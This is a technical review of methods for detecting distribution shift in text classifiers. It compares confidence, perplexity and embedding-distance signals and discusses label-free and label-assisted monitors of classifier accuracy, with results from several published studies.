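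### Why confidence ignores background features

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* derives which changes a classifier's confidence can register. Split the features of a text x into semantic features s and background features b. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label y is

p(y | x) ∝ p(b | y) p(s | y) p(y) ∝ p(s | y) p(y)

The first step treats s and b as independent once the label is known. In the second, p(b | y) cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1, because background features are by definition equally common under every label. The density of the text, p(x) = p(s) p(b), still includes the factor p(b).

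For example, suppose "beautiful" has a probability of 0.03 in positive reviews and 0.01 in negative ones, while "movie" has a probability of 0.05 in both and "book" 0.0005 in both. If half of all reviews are positive, "beautiful movie" and "beautiful book" are each positive with probability 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. The density of "beautiful book" is 0.00001, which is 100 times lower than the 0.001 for "beautiful movie".

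The paper confirms this in a simulation with 200 features and known distributions, where the best possible classifier gives every background feature a weight of zero. Its confidence could not detect background shifts of any size, while density detected large ones well. For semantic shifts, with 40 semantic and 160 background features, confidence generally did better than density. A likely reason is that the 160 unchanged features added random variation to the density score.

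The derivation also needs background and semantic features to be independent given the label, an assumption the paper doesn't state. The paper assumes that background features are independent of the label and of the semantic features, which doesn't guarantee this. Suppose half of all reviews are plain and half ironic, with equal praise and complaint in each style. In plain reviews, "great" appears in all the praise and none of the complaints. In ironic reviews, it appears in half of each. Style is then independent of both the label and the word, as the paper assumes. But the correct confidence is 100% for plain reviews and 50% for ironic ones, so confidence falls if irony becomes more common. Accuracy falls too, so in this case the drop in confidence correctly indicates a harmful background shift.

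Real classifiers also learn imperfect rules that may use background features, so the result must be tested on real text. Vocabulary and ontology signals should behave like density, because they count rare words and concepts whether or not they are relevant to the label. Feature-space signals depend on which information the embedding preserves.

### Uncertainty and distance as measures of origin

Li and colleagues claim that neither uncertainty nor feature distance directly measures an input's origin. They support this with experiments, nearly all of them on images.

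In a small example, a network trained to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy was then tested on dogs. Its embeddings of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats, because training had not required it to tell them apart. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

Li and colleagues ran a larger experiment to estimate how much of the problem lies in the embeddings themselves. They used four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each network, they trained a linear classifier, the "Oracle", to tell embeddings of ordinary images from embeddings of shifted ones, and tested it on held-out images. A real detector has no shifted examples to learn from, so they used the Oracle to represent the best possible feature-space detector. It could not cleanly separate the harder sets. Even with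 a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC for images of unseen categories was more than 5 points below perfect.

Mahalanobis distance did worse than the Oracle, largely because it uses many directions of the embedding that are irrelevant to the shift. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average when Li and colleagues used the shifted images to choose the best number of directions. But the 32 directions that helped most with one shifted set made detection worse on two others, so nobody can choose the right directions before knowing the shift.

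The Oracle's shortfall is not necessarily irreducible, although Li and colleagues call it that. The Oracle can draw only a flat boundary through the embedding space, and a detector with a curved boundary, such as Mahalanobis distance, could in principle separate inputs that the Oracle cannot. The overlap between the embeddings of cats and dogs is better evidence that embeddings can lack the necessary information.

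Networks can be uncertain about images from the original collection and are often confident about shifted ones. Photographs in the original collection that show several objects have more than one valid label, so networks are uncertain about them. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from images of unseen categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks and three shifted sets, a threshold on the top probability that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted 66.5% of shifted ones.

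The paper's one text experiment uses BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same kind of threshold, four uncertainty scores accepted 95.0–95.7% of sentence pairs based on image captions and 82.6–88.4% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. A random score would accept 95%, so the uncertainty scores detected the caption pairs no better than chance at this threshold. The caption pairs pose the same task in another genre, and according to the derivation, confidence should miss this kind of shift.

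Combining the two signals does not reliably solve the problem. When Li and colleagues added a normalized Mahalanobis score to the top probability, it helped some networks on one shifted set but gave no clear advantage on the other two. The classifier computes its probabilities from the embedding, so neither signal contains information that the embedding lacks.

A density score computed from the text itself avoids the embedding, but a low density doesn't show that a text comes from a new distribution. That probability depends on the ratio of the text's density under the new distribution to its density under the old one. Suppose ordinary values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and shifted values follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. An exact model of the ordinary values gives −2 and 2 the same density, although −2 is almost certainly ordinary. Using this density to detect shifted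 values gives an AUROC of 0.86, while ranking by the values themselves gives 0.92.

### Predicting errors instead of origin

One reply to Li and colleagues is that practitioners mainly want to know about errors, whatever the cause. Uncertainty suits this aim better. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate on the new data, its expected accuracy is the average of its top probabilities. Three documents with top probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give an expected accuracy of 80%.

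Li and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that for mild covariate shifts, a classifier that stays accurate is often more useful than a detector that flags the inputs. The two goals can conflict. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a set of outliers, its accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10%.

But assuming that the probabilities are accurate on new data means assuming something about the labels. In the skateboarding example, the average top probability is the same in both worlds but the accuracy differs, so the two can match in at most one world.

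The benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues allows a practical test. They count a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which was true of seven of the 14. Each detector judged batches of 128 items, with a threshold set to give 5% false alarms when nothing had shifted. The items were rows of tables or stored embeddings, including embeddings from two text collections. Averaging the results over the datasets in each group gives these rates:

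| Signal | Harmful shifts: batches flagged | Benign shifts: batches not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 95% | 45% |
| Entropy | 96% | 42% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 13% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 61% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 86% | 14% |
| Change in output probabilities | 88% | 47% |

The two uncertainty signals detected more harmful shifts than any of the distances, which supports the reply. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. The top probability flagged every batch there, while Mahalanobis distance flagged 32%. But the top probability also flagged more than half of the benign batches, so a high alarm rate is weak evidence of harm. The comparison also depends on the cut-off between harmful and benign. Two of the shifts counted as benign lowered accuracy by 4.4 and 4.5 points, and some operators would want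 an alarm for those.

### Guarantees from disagreement

The simplest assumption that makes a guarantee possible is that the labelling rule stays the same. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* uses this assumption to analyse a monitor called D3M. Many classifiers fit the same training data about equally well. They tend to agree on inputs whose labels the training data determine and disagree on others, so growing disagreement suggests that the deployed classifier is receiving inputs outside the range its training supports.

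D3M works in three steps:

1. Train the classifier with a final layer that produces a distribution of scores for each label instead of one fixed score.
2. Take many samples of held-out source data. For each sample, draw alternative sets of predictions, measure how often each set disagrees with the classifier, and record the highest rate.
3. Compute the same highest rate for a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 95% of the recorded rates.

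The proofs cover an idealized version with two labels, which searches all classifiers in a given family whose error on source data is below a limit. Deterioration here means that at least one of these classifiers disagrees with the deployed one more often on new data than on source data. When there is no deterioration in this sense, the false-alarm rate exceeds the chosen level by at most a term that shrinks exponentially with the amount of training data.

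Detection depends on the highest rate at which any classifier in the search disagrees with the deployed one. If this maximum is higher on new data than on old, the monitor detects the deterioration with high probability, given enough data. Otherwise, its detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate, however many new inputs it receives. This can happen when the deployed classifier is poorly trained, because the alternatives already disagree with it widely on the old data.

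If the labelling rule is unchanged and belongs to the family of alternative classifiers, any real loss of accuracy implies a rise in disagreement, because the correct rule disagrees with the deployed classifier more often. But disagreement can also rise without a loss of accuracy, because an alternative may disagree with the deployed classifier on new inputs and be wrong about them.

The paper offers a lemma for the reverse direction, but its condition cannot be met. The lemma assumes that the share of inputs in any set changes by at most κ between old and new data, and it requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the classifier's source error. The inputs on which two classifiers disagree are one such set, so disagreement can rise by at most κ, and an alarm from D3M therefore does not prove harm.

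The paper tests D3M on tabular data and images, not text. D3M flagged 69%, 74% and 99% of 50-example batches on three harmful shifts. It raised few alarms on hospital records from 2018 onwards, where the model's accuracy had hardly changed.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a related monitor, CALD, for prior-fitted networks, which are pretrained on millions of synthetic tables and classify new rows by comparing them with labelled examples supplied as input. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the network to change its earlier predictions on the new batch while still classifying a small labelled set from the source data correctly. If the batch resembles the source data, these objectives conflict and the error on the labelled set stays high. If the batch differs from the source data, the network can meet both objectives and the error falls. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the error is unusually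 low.

Their theorem guarantees this difference only for very large shifts, and its condition held on none of the ten benchmarks they checked. The proof relies on interference between the two goals, which did follow the predicted pattern on nine of the ten. A separate result limits the false alarm rate when nothing has shifted. With a target of 5% and 50 calibration runs, the rate is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. That limit doesn't cover their main results, because they used known shifted data to choose the learning rate.

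### Why a visible shift cannot measure harm

A lemma by Nguyen and colleagues shows why such monitors raise false alarms even if the labelling rule never changes. Let M be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let P(M) and Q(M) be the shares of old and new inputs in M. Accuracy falls by Q(M) − P(M), so changes among the inputs that the classifier gets right do not affect accuracy.

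Suppose a news classifier is wrong only on satire, which makes up 5% of articles. If sports coverage grows from 10% to 40% of articles and politics shrinks by the same amount, the inputs change greatly but accuracy stays at 95%. If satire instead grows from 5% to 15%, the inputs change less but accuracy falls to 85%. A feature-space score responds to both changes. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no monitor of this kind can be perfectly calibrated to harm.

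Labels from the source period give partial knowledge of M. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5% of short documents and 25% of long ones in held-out source data. If long documents grow from 10% to 40% of the total, the classifier's expected error rate rises from 7% to 13%. Nguyen and colleagues sketch a signal based on this kind of reweighting but leave its development to future work. Reweighting requires that the labelling rule stay the same and that new documents be similar enough to the old ones for the old error rates to apply.

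### What a few new labels add

With some labels from the new data, a monitor can limit false alarms without assuming anything about how the labelling rule changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few true labels with many labels from another model. Suppose the deployed classifier disagrees with that model on 12% of unlabelled documents. On a small sample with true labels, the classifier disagrees with that model on 10% of documents but is wrong on 15%. The estimated error rate is then 12 + (15 − 10) = 17%.

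The labelled and unlabelled documents come from the same current distribution, so the labelling model's mistakes cancel on average, even if the model is poor. A better model makes the estimate less noisy. In world B of the skateboarding example, the true labels would reveal the errors on "sick".

The monitor averages the estimated error since deployment and raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on this average exceeds the original error plus a tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit (25% in most of the experiments) under any shift.

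The method doesn't guarantee prompt detection. In an image experiment with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step, the average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a version that used only the true labels. In a question-answering experiment, the error passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the unlabelled data and step 530 without it. The unlabelled data therefore saved 30 to 40 steps out of several hundred.

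Averaging the error rate over the whole deployment adds to the delay in detecting a shift. If the error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 334 steps to exceed 10%.

A label-free monitor in the same image experiment raised no alarm. It flags inputs with a high uncertainty score as likely errors, then subtracts the rate of wrong flags on source data from the share of new inputs it flags. If it flags 30% of new inputs and wrongly flagged 10% of source inputs, the estimated error rate on the new inputs is at least 20%. This bound holds only if the rate of wrong flags on the new data doesn't exceed the source rate plus the rate of missed errors, which nobody can check without new labels.

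The version with true labels requires the labelled documents to be a random sample of current ones. A team that labels only flagged documents doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a bank that learns of defaults months after making the loans.

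## Experiments with constructed shifts

Researchers who construct a shift know which documents come from the new distribution, and they usually have the correct labels. They train a classifier on one collection, then test it on a mix of documents from that collection and documents from elsewhere. For a background shift, the added documents come from another genre or domain, but the classification task is the same. For a semantic shift, the researchers leave some classes out of training and add documents from those classes to the test set. When they compute AUROC, they count the documents from the new distribution as the positive cases.

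### Confidence and perplexity

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, published in 2021, Arora, Huang and He compared two detectors on 14 pairs of collections. One was the top probability of a RoBERTa classifier. The other was the perplexity of GPT-2, a language model of similar size that predicts each token from the ones before it. They first trained GPT-2 on the classifier's training texts, without the labels. The perplexity of a text of T tokens is

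PPL(x) = exp[−(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Unfamiliar words raise both perplexity and a vocabulary signal, but perplexity also depends on word order.

Confidence detected both semantic shifts better than perplexity did. For a classifier trained on the five most common categories of HuffPost news and tested on articles from the other 36, confidence had an AUROC of 0.789 and perplexity 0.602. For a classifier trained on four of 14 classes of Wikipedia article, the scores were 0.888 and 0.754.

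The other 12 pairs were background shifts. Six paired three collections of reviews with one another: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (long film reviews) and Yelp (business reviews). The other six used SNLI, MNLI and RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Trained on → tested on | Change in accuracy (points) | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
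| SNLI → RTE | −22.6 | 0.946 | 0.787 |
| SNLI → MNLI | −12.2 | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| Yelp → SST-2 | −9.3 | 0.989 | 0.859 |
| MNLI → RTE | −8.3 | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | −6.3 | 0.969 | 0.826 |
| Yelp → IMDB | −5.0 | 0.866 | 0.618 |
| MNLI → SNLI | −4.4 | 0.757 | 0.561 |
| SST-2 → IMDB | −1.8 | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| IMDB → Yelp | −0.1 | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| SST-2 → Yelp | +0.6 | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| RTE → MNLI | +2.2 | 0.814 | 0.555 |
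| RTE → SNLI | +6.9 | 0.812 | 0.451 |

Perplexity had the higher AUROC on 11 of the 12 pairs, as the theory of background features predicts. But a high AUROC did not reliably indicate a loss of accuracy. Perplexity separated SST-2 from Yelp almost perfectly, although accuracy rose slightly on Yelp and nearly all the alarms would have been needless. It scored about the same on the shift from SNLI to RTE, where accuracy fell by 22.6 points and an alarm would have been justified.

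Confidence tracked the loss of accuracy more closely than perplexity did. Across the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between accuracy loss and AUROC was 0.83 for confidence and 0.20 for perplexity, though these figures are rough because the pairs reuse the same six collections. Arora and colleagues' explanation is that a well-calibrated classifier is confident about the new texts it classifies correctly. Confidence was still far from reliable on the most harmful shift, where it ranked about one in five pairs of documents in the wrong order.

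Perplexity did worse only on the MNLI to RTE pair. MNLI draws its sentences from several genres, so few other texts may have high perplexity under a language model trained on it. Perplexity's two lowest scores in the table come from models trained on MNLI, which fits this explanation.

Two further experiments varied the size of the shift. In one, the researchers appended 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to film-review sentences, using Wikipedia text for the ordinary examples and online comments for the shifted ones. Longer additions improved detection with perplexity much more than detection with confidence. In the other, they moved more and more news categories out of the training data, and detection improved more with confidence than with perplexity.

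### Challenge sets

The confidence and perplexity detectors both did much worse on most of the eight challenge sets, which people or programs write to expose a classifier's weaknesses. In one set, annotators reversed the sentiment of film reviews with as few changes as possible. On these edited reviews, confidence had an AUROC of 0.637 and perplexity had 0.535.

Perplexity sometimes ranked the altered texts as more ordinary than the originals. When a program appended "and true is true" five times to a sentence, the AUROC was 0.196. For pairs of sentences that differ mainly in that one has a word where the other has its antonym, it was 0.045. Repeated words are easy to predict, so they lower perplexity, and someone could evade such a detector by adding them to a document. A detector that also flagged unusually low perplexity might catch these cases.

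Confidence detected shift poorly on six of the seven sets built for sentence pairs, scoring between 0.516 and 0.617. Classifiers often learn to treat a large overlap in words as evidence that one sentence follows from the other. The altered pairs keep the overlap but have a different answer, so the classifier is confidently wrong. Confidence did better on questions of numerical reasoning, scoring 0.758, and perplexity scored 0.983 on HANS, a set of sentences built from fixed templates.

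The changes were easy to detect with labelled examples of each shift, which a deployed detector does not have. Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-count model on such examples, and its AUROC was at least 0.973 on all seven sentence-pair sets.

### Distances in embedding space

Early studies of feature-space signals appeared to show that Mahalanobis distance detects shift better than confidence does. Podolskiy and colleagues tested it on requests to dialogue systems, using a RoBERTa model that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled requests. Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than confidence on all three main collections: 0.984 against 0.971, 0.998 against 0.993, and 0.976 against 0.953.

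They traced the result to the shape of the embedding space. After fine-tuning on 150 types of request, the class means pointed in nearly unrelated directions (average cosine similarity 0), while requests lay close to their own class mean (0.96). A request of an unknown type tends to fall outside these clusters. The advantage of Mahalanobis distance over confidence depends on the encoder. With a convolutional network, the class means had a similarity of 0.35, and Mahalanobis distance did worse than confidence on one of the collections (0.871 against 0.937).

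The remaining errors mostly involved requests close in meaning to a known type. For example, the system had a class for sending a text message and wrongly accepted a request to read one.

In *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021) found a larger gap between Mahalanobis distance and confidence. They trained classifiers on reviews, questions or newsgroup posts and took the shifted texts from other tasks. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.985 and confidence 0.941. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary texts, Mahalanobis distance missed 7.3% of the shifted texts and confidence missed 35.0%. The gap almost disappeared when the shifted texts were a held-out class from the same collection. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.755 on questions and 0.772 on newsgroup posts, against 0.737 and 0.764 for confidence. An extra training objective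 that pushes the classes apart raised the Mahalanobis average on texts from other tasks to 0.995, but no method reached 0.80 on a held-out class.

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) reports results for distances computed from the embeddings of a RoBERTa model that had not been fine-tuned. Skipping fine-tuning raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.893 to 0.996 when a classifier of IMDB reviews received SST-2 sentences, but lowered it from 0.877 to 0.550, barely above chance, for unseen categories of news. The AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance also rose for the SST-2 sentences and fell for the news, but the fall was smaller, from 0.925 to 0.816.

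Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, put all these signals through the same eight tests. The averages over four background shifts and four semantic shifts were as follows:

| Signal | AUROC, background shift | AUROC, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Perplexity | 0.74 | 0.61 |
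| Mahalanobis distance, fine-tuned embeddings | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance, pretrained embeddings | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, fine-tuned embeddings | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, pretrained embeddings | 0.93 | 0.79 |

These results explain much of the disagreement between the earlier studies. The first two rows match what Arora and colleagues found. A distance can outperform both of those signals, but which distance does depends on the embeddings and the kind of shift. Pretrained embeddings retain general features such as length and style, which distinguish one genre from another. Fine-tuning groups the embeddings by class, which makes unseen classes easier to detect but discards much of the information about genre.

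Chen and colleagues checked this explanation while fine-tuning a model on SST-2. At intervals, they tested whether a simple classifier could tell from a sentence's embedding how long the sentence was, or whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The classifier got worse at both tasks during training, and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews also fell, although accuracy on SST-2 rose. They then tried training methods that preserve more of the pretrained features. With a threshold that again accepts 95% of ordinary texts, the best method cut the share of background-shifted texts that Mahalanobis distance missed from 81% to 60%, but raised the share of texts from unseen classes that it missed from 34% to 42%. The trade-off therefore persisted when the researchers changed the features deliberately, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than the parallel decline alone.

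GNOME, the detector the paper proposes, standardizes the two Mahalanobis distances and averages them. It missed 36.5% of shifted texts over the eight tests, compared with 44.6% for the best existing method. It did slightly worse than pretrained embeddings on background shifts and slightly worse than fine-tuned embeddings on unseen classes. It therefore mainly suits a team that doesn't know which kind of shift to expect. It also requires running a second model, because the pretrained encoder cannot classify the documents.

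Pretrained embeddings have a high average, but their results vary widely. Mahalanobis distance computed from them missed less than 2% of the shifted texts when the two collections were IMDB and SST-2. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 sentences 19, so a program that only counted words could separate most of them. On two collections of toxic and harmless messages, from Twitter and from Wikipedia comments, the same method missed 44% of the shifted texts in one direction and 74% in the other.

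### Why the rankings still vary

Even with the same kind of shift, results differ between encoders and between training runs. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) reused the collections of Zhou and colleagues with three encoders, three random seeds and several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Mahalanobis distance clearly beat confidence with BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa (0.959 against 0.896). With RoBERTa the two scores were nearly the same (0.917 and 0.914), but at thresholds that caught 95% of the shifted texts, Mahalanobis distance raised false alarms on 21.6% of ordinary texts and confidence on 39.1%.

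The detection performance of Mahalanobis distance with RoBERTa had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across collections, seeds and checkpoints, so a lead of one or two points in a single run is weak evidence that one method is better. Longer fine-tuning generally made detection worse, even though the classifier showed no sign of overfitting. The checkpoint with the best accuracy may therefore be a poor choice for detection.

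Larger models do not reliably improve detection. Arora and colleagues found that a larger RoBERTa classifier matched perplexity at detecting one background shift. But Chen and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance on pretrained embeddings missed 30% of background-shifted texts with the smaller RoBERTa and 59% with the larger one.

Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, compared eight detectors that a team can add to a finished classifier. The list included neither Mahalanobis distance nor perplexity. Nearest-neighbour distance and ViM, which combines the embedding with the logits, did best. A classifier trained on seven categories of news received several kinds of unfamiliar text:

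| New texts | Top probability | Nearest-neighbour distance | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other news categories | 0.742 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| Twitter posts on similar topics | 0.748 | 0.929 | 0.892 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.906 |
| Texts in other languages | 0.951 | 0.996 | 0.981 |
| Random words from the known categories | 0.590 | 0.676 | 0.607 |

The last row shows results for nonsense headlines, which the researchers made by shuffling words within each known category. A person would reject these headlines at once, but no detector scored above 0.676. The classifier and the detectors built on it seem to respond much more to which words occur than to their order. Perplexity depends on word order, so it might have done better.

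Two of these studies fine-tuned the same size of RoBERTa on IMDB and used nearest-neighbour distance to detect SST-2 sentences. Uppaal and colleagues trained for ten epochs and report an AUROC of 0.865. Baran and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation score and report 0.978. Given how much checkpoints matter, this difference in training may account for part of the gap.

### Text experiments from 2025 and 2026

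The close link between confidence and harm in the 2021 table does not hold for every classifier. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a harmful shift that hardly showed in the classifier's confidence. A RoBERTa classifier that separates human from AI-written text did clearly worse on each of ten subject domains held out of its training. It still gave 99.4% of 10,000 texts from those domains a probability of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, so a rule that flags top probabilities below 0.95 would have flagged only 0.6% of the texts.

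*Trust The Typical* (2026) tested distance-based detectors on toxic text, fitting them only to in-distribution examples. Nearest-neighbour distance reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84 on six toxicity tests, but its false-positive rate at 95% recall was between 81% and 94%, compared with 95% for a random score. On six other tests in the same comparison, its AUROC ranged from 0.22 to 0.67. These results qualify the near-perfect scores of 2021 and 2023, most of which came from collections that differed in task, length or genre. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes detection methods designed for natural language as "still underexplored".

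### Noise added to embeddings

A classifier can also fail when the texts stay the same, for example if a company updates the language model that computes the classifier's embeddings but keeps the classifier trained on the old embeddings. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN'T BELIEVE IT'S NOT ROBUST*, simulated this with 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They took 896-dimensional embeddings from a small Qwen language model, scaled each to length 1, and trained a logistic regression on them. Then they added random noise to the test embeddings, rescaled them to length 1, and ran the unchanged classifier on them.

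The classifier's own AUROC, for ranking toxic comments above harmless ones, fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, which is guessing. Its accuracy was 51.7%. Mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. (Another figure in the paper, that 38.4% of all comments were confident errors, would make this share about 80%.)

The noise changes the classifier's raw score without pulling it towards zero. If a comment's score is 2, the classifier gives its label a probability of 0.88. Noise of −4 turns the score into −2, and the classifier then gives the opposite label the same probability.

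Sahoo and colleagues conclude that standard monitoring would miss such a failure. That is right for a rule that flags individual comments with low confidence, but a monitor that tests batches would detect the change. Confidence in a two-label task lies between 0.5 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.25, and the mean over the 2,000 test comments has a standard error below 0.006. A fall of 0.12 is more than 20 times as large. The monitor would still underestimate the damage, since a mean confidence of 0.73 suggests an accuracy of 73%.

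The paper describes the noise level of 0.02 as a drift of about one degree, but its formula for random noise gives a much larger angle. The formula adds independent noise with standard deviation 0.02 to each of the 896 coordinates, so the total noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60. This noise is nearly perpendicular to the original embedding, which has length 1, so the embedding rotates by about arctan(0.60) = 31 degrees. The appendix uses the same total in its calculation of signal and noise, where 896 × 0.02² = 0.36, the square of 0.60. At the noise level of 0.028, for which the paper reports an AUROC of 0.4975, the angle is about 40 degrees. Because these disturbances are large, the experiment doesn't show that a tiny random disturbance ruins the classifier.

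The paper's second kind of drift, which adds the same small vector to every embedding, does correspond to about one degree at a level of 0.02. This would change a linear classifier's score by the same amount for every comment, leaving the comments' ranking and the AUROC unchanged apart from a slight effect of the rescaling. But the paper reports that AUROC collapsed under this drift too, at its highest level of 0.15, which is hard to reconcile with the published formula.

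Vocabulary and ontology signals cannot detect this kind of failure, because the words of the comments do not change. The paper suggests checking the length of the embeddings in future work, but that check cannot detect the failure either if the system rescales all embeddings to length 1. Mahalanobis distance is more promising, because noise in every coordinate adds variation in directions where ordinary embeddings hardly vary. However, the paper does not test any distance measure, and it acknowledges that real model updates may change embeddings in other ways.

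### How the choice of shift affects the result

Constructed shifts let a researcher change one thing at a time. The experiment with appended text, for instance, kept the film-review sentences and varied only the unrelated words after them, so the change in AUROC must come from those words. Constructed shifts can also prove that a signal can fail. One set of antonym pairs is enough to prove that perplexity can rank shifted texts as unusually normal, whereas a high score on film reviews is weak evidence of how well a signal will work on another collection.

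The difficulty of the test depends on which classes the researcher holds out. *Text Meets Topology* (2025) controls this by prompting a language model to hold out classes either similar or dissimilar to the remaining ones. Other studies choose the classes at random, and their results vary widely. Podolskiy and colleagues split seven types of request at random. When Mahalanobis distance caught 95% of the unfamiliar requests, it also flagged an average of 12.3% of the ordinary ones, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points. Detection was much worse when two similar types fell on opposite sides of the split.

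Researchers also choose how many shifted documents to include. In the test by Podolskiy and colleagues with 150 known types of request, 1,000 of the 5,500 test requests were of unknown types. A detector using Mahalanobis distance caught 95% of them while flagging 6.8% of the ordinary requests, so about three in four flags were correct. If only one request in 100 were of an unknown type, about one in eight of its flags would be correct, although its AUROC would be the same.

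AUROC also doesn't measure whether two detectors flag the same documents. Suppose 100 documents in a batch have shifted and each of two detectors catches 50 of them. Together they might catch 50 or all 100, and their separate scores would be the same in both cases.

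## Experiments that predict the classifier's own errors

Other studies score a detector by how well it predicts the classifier's errors, regardless of where the documents came from. Some rank individual documents by their risk of error, while others estimate the classifier's accuracy on a whole collection.

### Estimating the loss for a whole collection

In *To Annotate or Not*, Elsahar and Gallé (2019) tried to predict a classifier's loss of accuracy from measures of shift. They trained a sentiment classifier on each of 23 collections of reviews, from 21 Amazon product categories, Yelp and IMDB, and tested it on the other 22. This gave 506 pairs of training and test collections with a known loss.

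The researchers compared three kinds of measure. The simplest is the fall in the classifier's average top probability. In the second, reverse classification, the classifier labels the new texts, and the researchers train a second classifier on those labels and check how much worse it does on held-out source texts. The third uses a separate model trained to tell source texts from new ones. Its score is 0 if the model does no better than chance and 1 if it makes no mistakes.

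A model of this last kind can succeed by using features unrelated to the task, such as the "To:" line in emails. Elsahar and Gallé therefore trained another version on the sentiment classifier's own final embeddings. They fitted a straight line relating each measure to the known losses on labelled collections, then used the line to predict the loss on a new collection. With the embedding version, the predictions were off by 2.15 percentage points on average, compared with 5.2 points when guessing the average loss every time.

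The same amount of measured shift reduced accuracy more for some classifiers than for others. A team therefore needs labelled datasets from several other domains to learn how its own classifier responds, although three were enough for acceptable predictions. Do, Gaspers and colleagues (2021) later built a regression of this kind for deployed speech systems in *Predicting temporal performance drop of deployed production spoken language understanding models*.

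### Predicting individual errors from one labelled domain

Chang and colleagues needed labels from only one domain, because they fitted their regressions to individual documents instead of whole collections. They fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa classifier for each training domain in three sets of data:

- **Product categories:** Amazon reviews in 43 categories, with one- and two-star reviews as negative and four- and five-star reviews as positive.
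- **Later years:** Amazon reviews from 2001 to 2015, with the same mix of categories and equal numbers of positive and negative reviews each year. They tested each classifier only on years after its training year.
- **Other genres:** MNLI sentence pairs, with five genres for training and ten for testing.

For each classifier, they took held-out labelled documents from its training domain and recorded which ones it classified correctly. They then trained a logistic regression to predict, from one or more drift scores, the probability that the classifier is right about a document. They applied the regression unchanged to other domains and averaged its probabilities over each domain's documents to estimate the classifier's accuracy there.

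The table gives the results outside the training domain. AUROC measures how well the regression ranks individual documents. The percentage is the accuracy estimate's error relative to the error from assuming accuracy has not changed.

| Input to the regression | Product categories | Later years | Other genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, pretrained embeddings | 0.558 / 93.6% | 0.559 / 91.8% | 0.508 / 107.5% |
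| Vocabulary | 0.570 / 51.8% | 0.571 / 105.8% | 0.500 / 81.5% |
| Grammar | 0.575 / 91.4% | 0.581 / 146.1% | 0.531 / 80.6% |
| Word meaning | 0.591 / 58.4% | 0.586 / 110.4% | 0.521 / 79.1% |
| Vocabulary, grammar and word meaning | 0.601 / 52.4% | 0.596 / 84.8% | 0.531 / 81.0% |
| Distance, fine-tuned embeddings | 0.822 / 81.9% | 0.834 / 236.7% | 0.683 / 141.9% |

Distance in the fine-tuned embedding space ranked errors far better than any other signal. Fine-tuning must account for most of this advantage, since the same distance computed from pretrained embeddings performed close to chance. The vocabulary, grammar and word-meaning scores predicted individual errors poorly, even in combination. On the sentence pairs, vocabulary alone had an AUROC of 0.500.

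For estimating accuracy, the order was nearly reversed. The combination beat the no-change assumption on all three sets of data, while fine-tuned distance did so only across product categories. On data from later years, the three scores beat it only when combined. The scores are only partly correlated (0.10 to 0.50), so combining them can correct some of the mistakes each makes alone.

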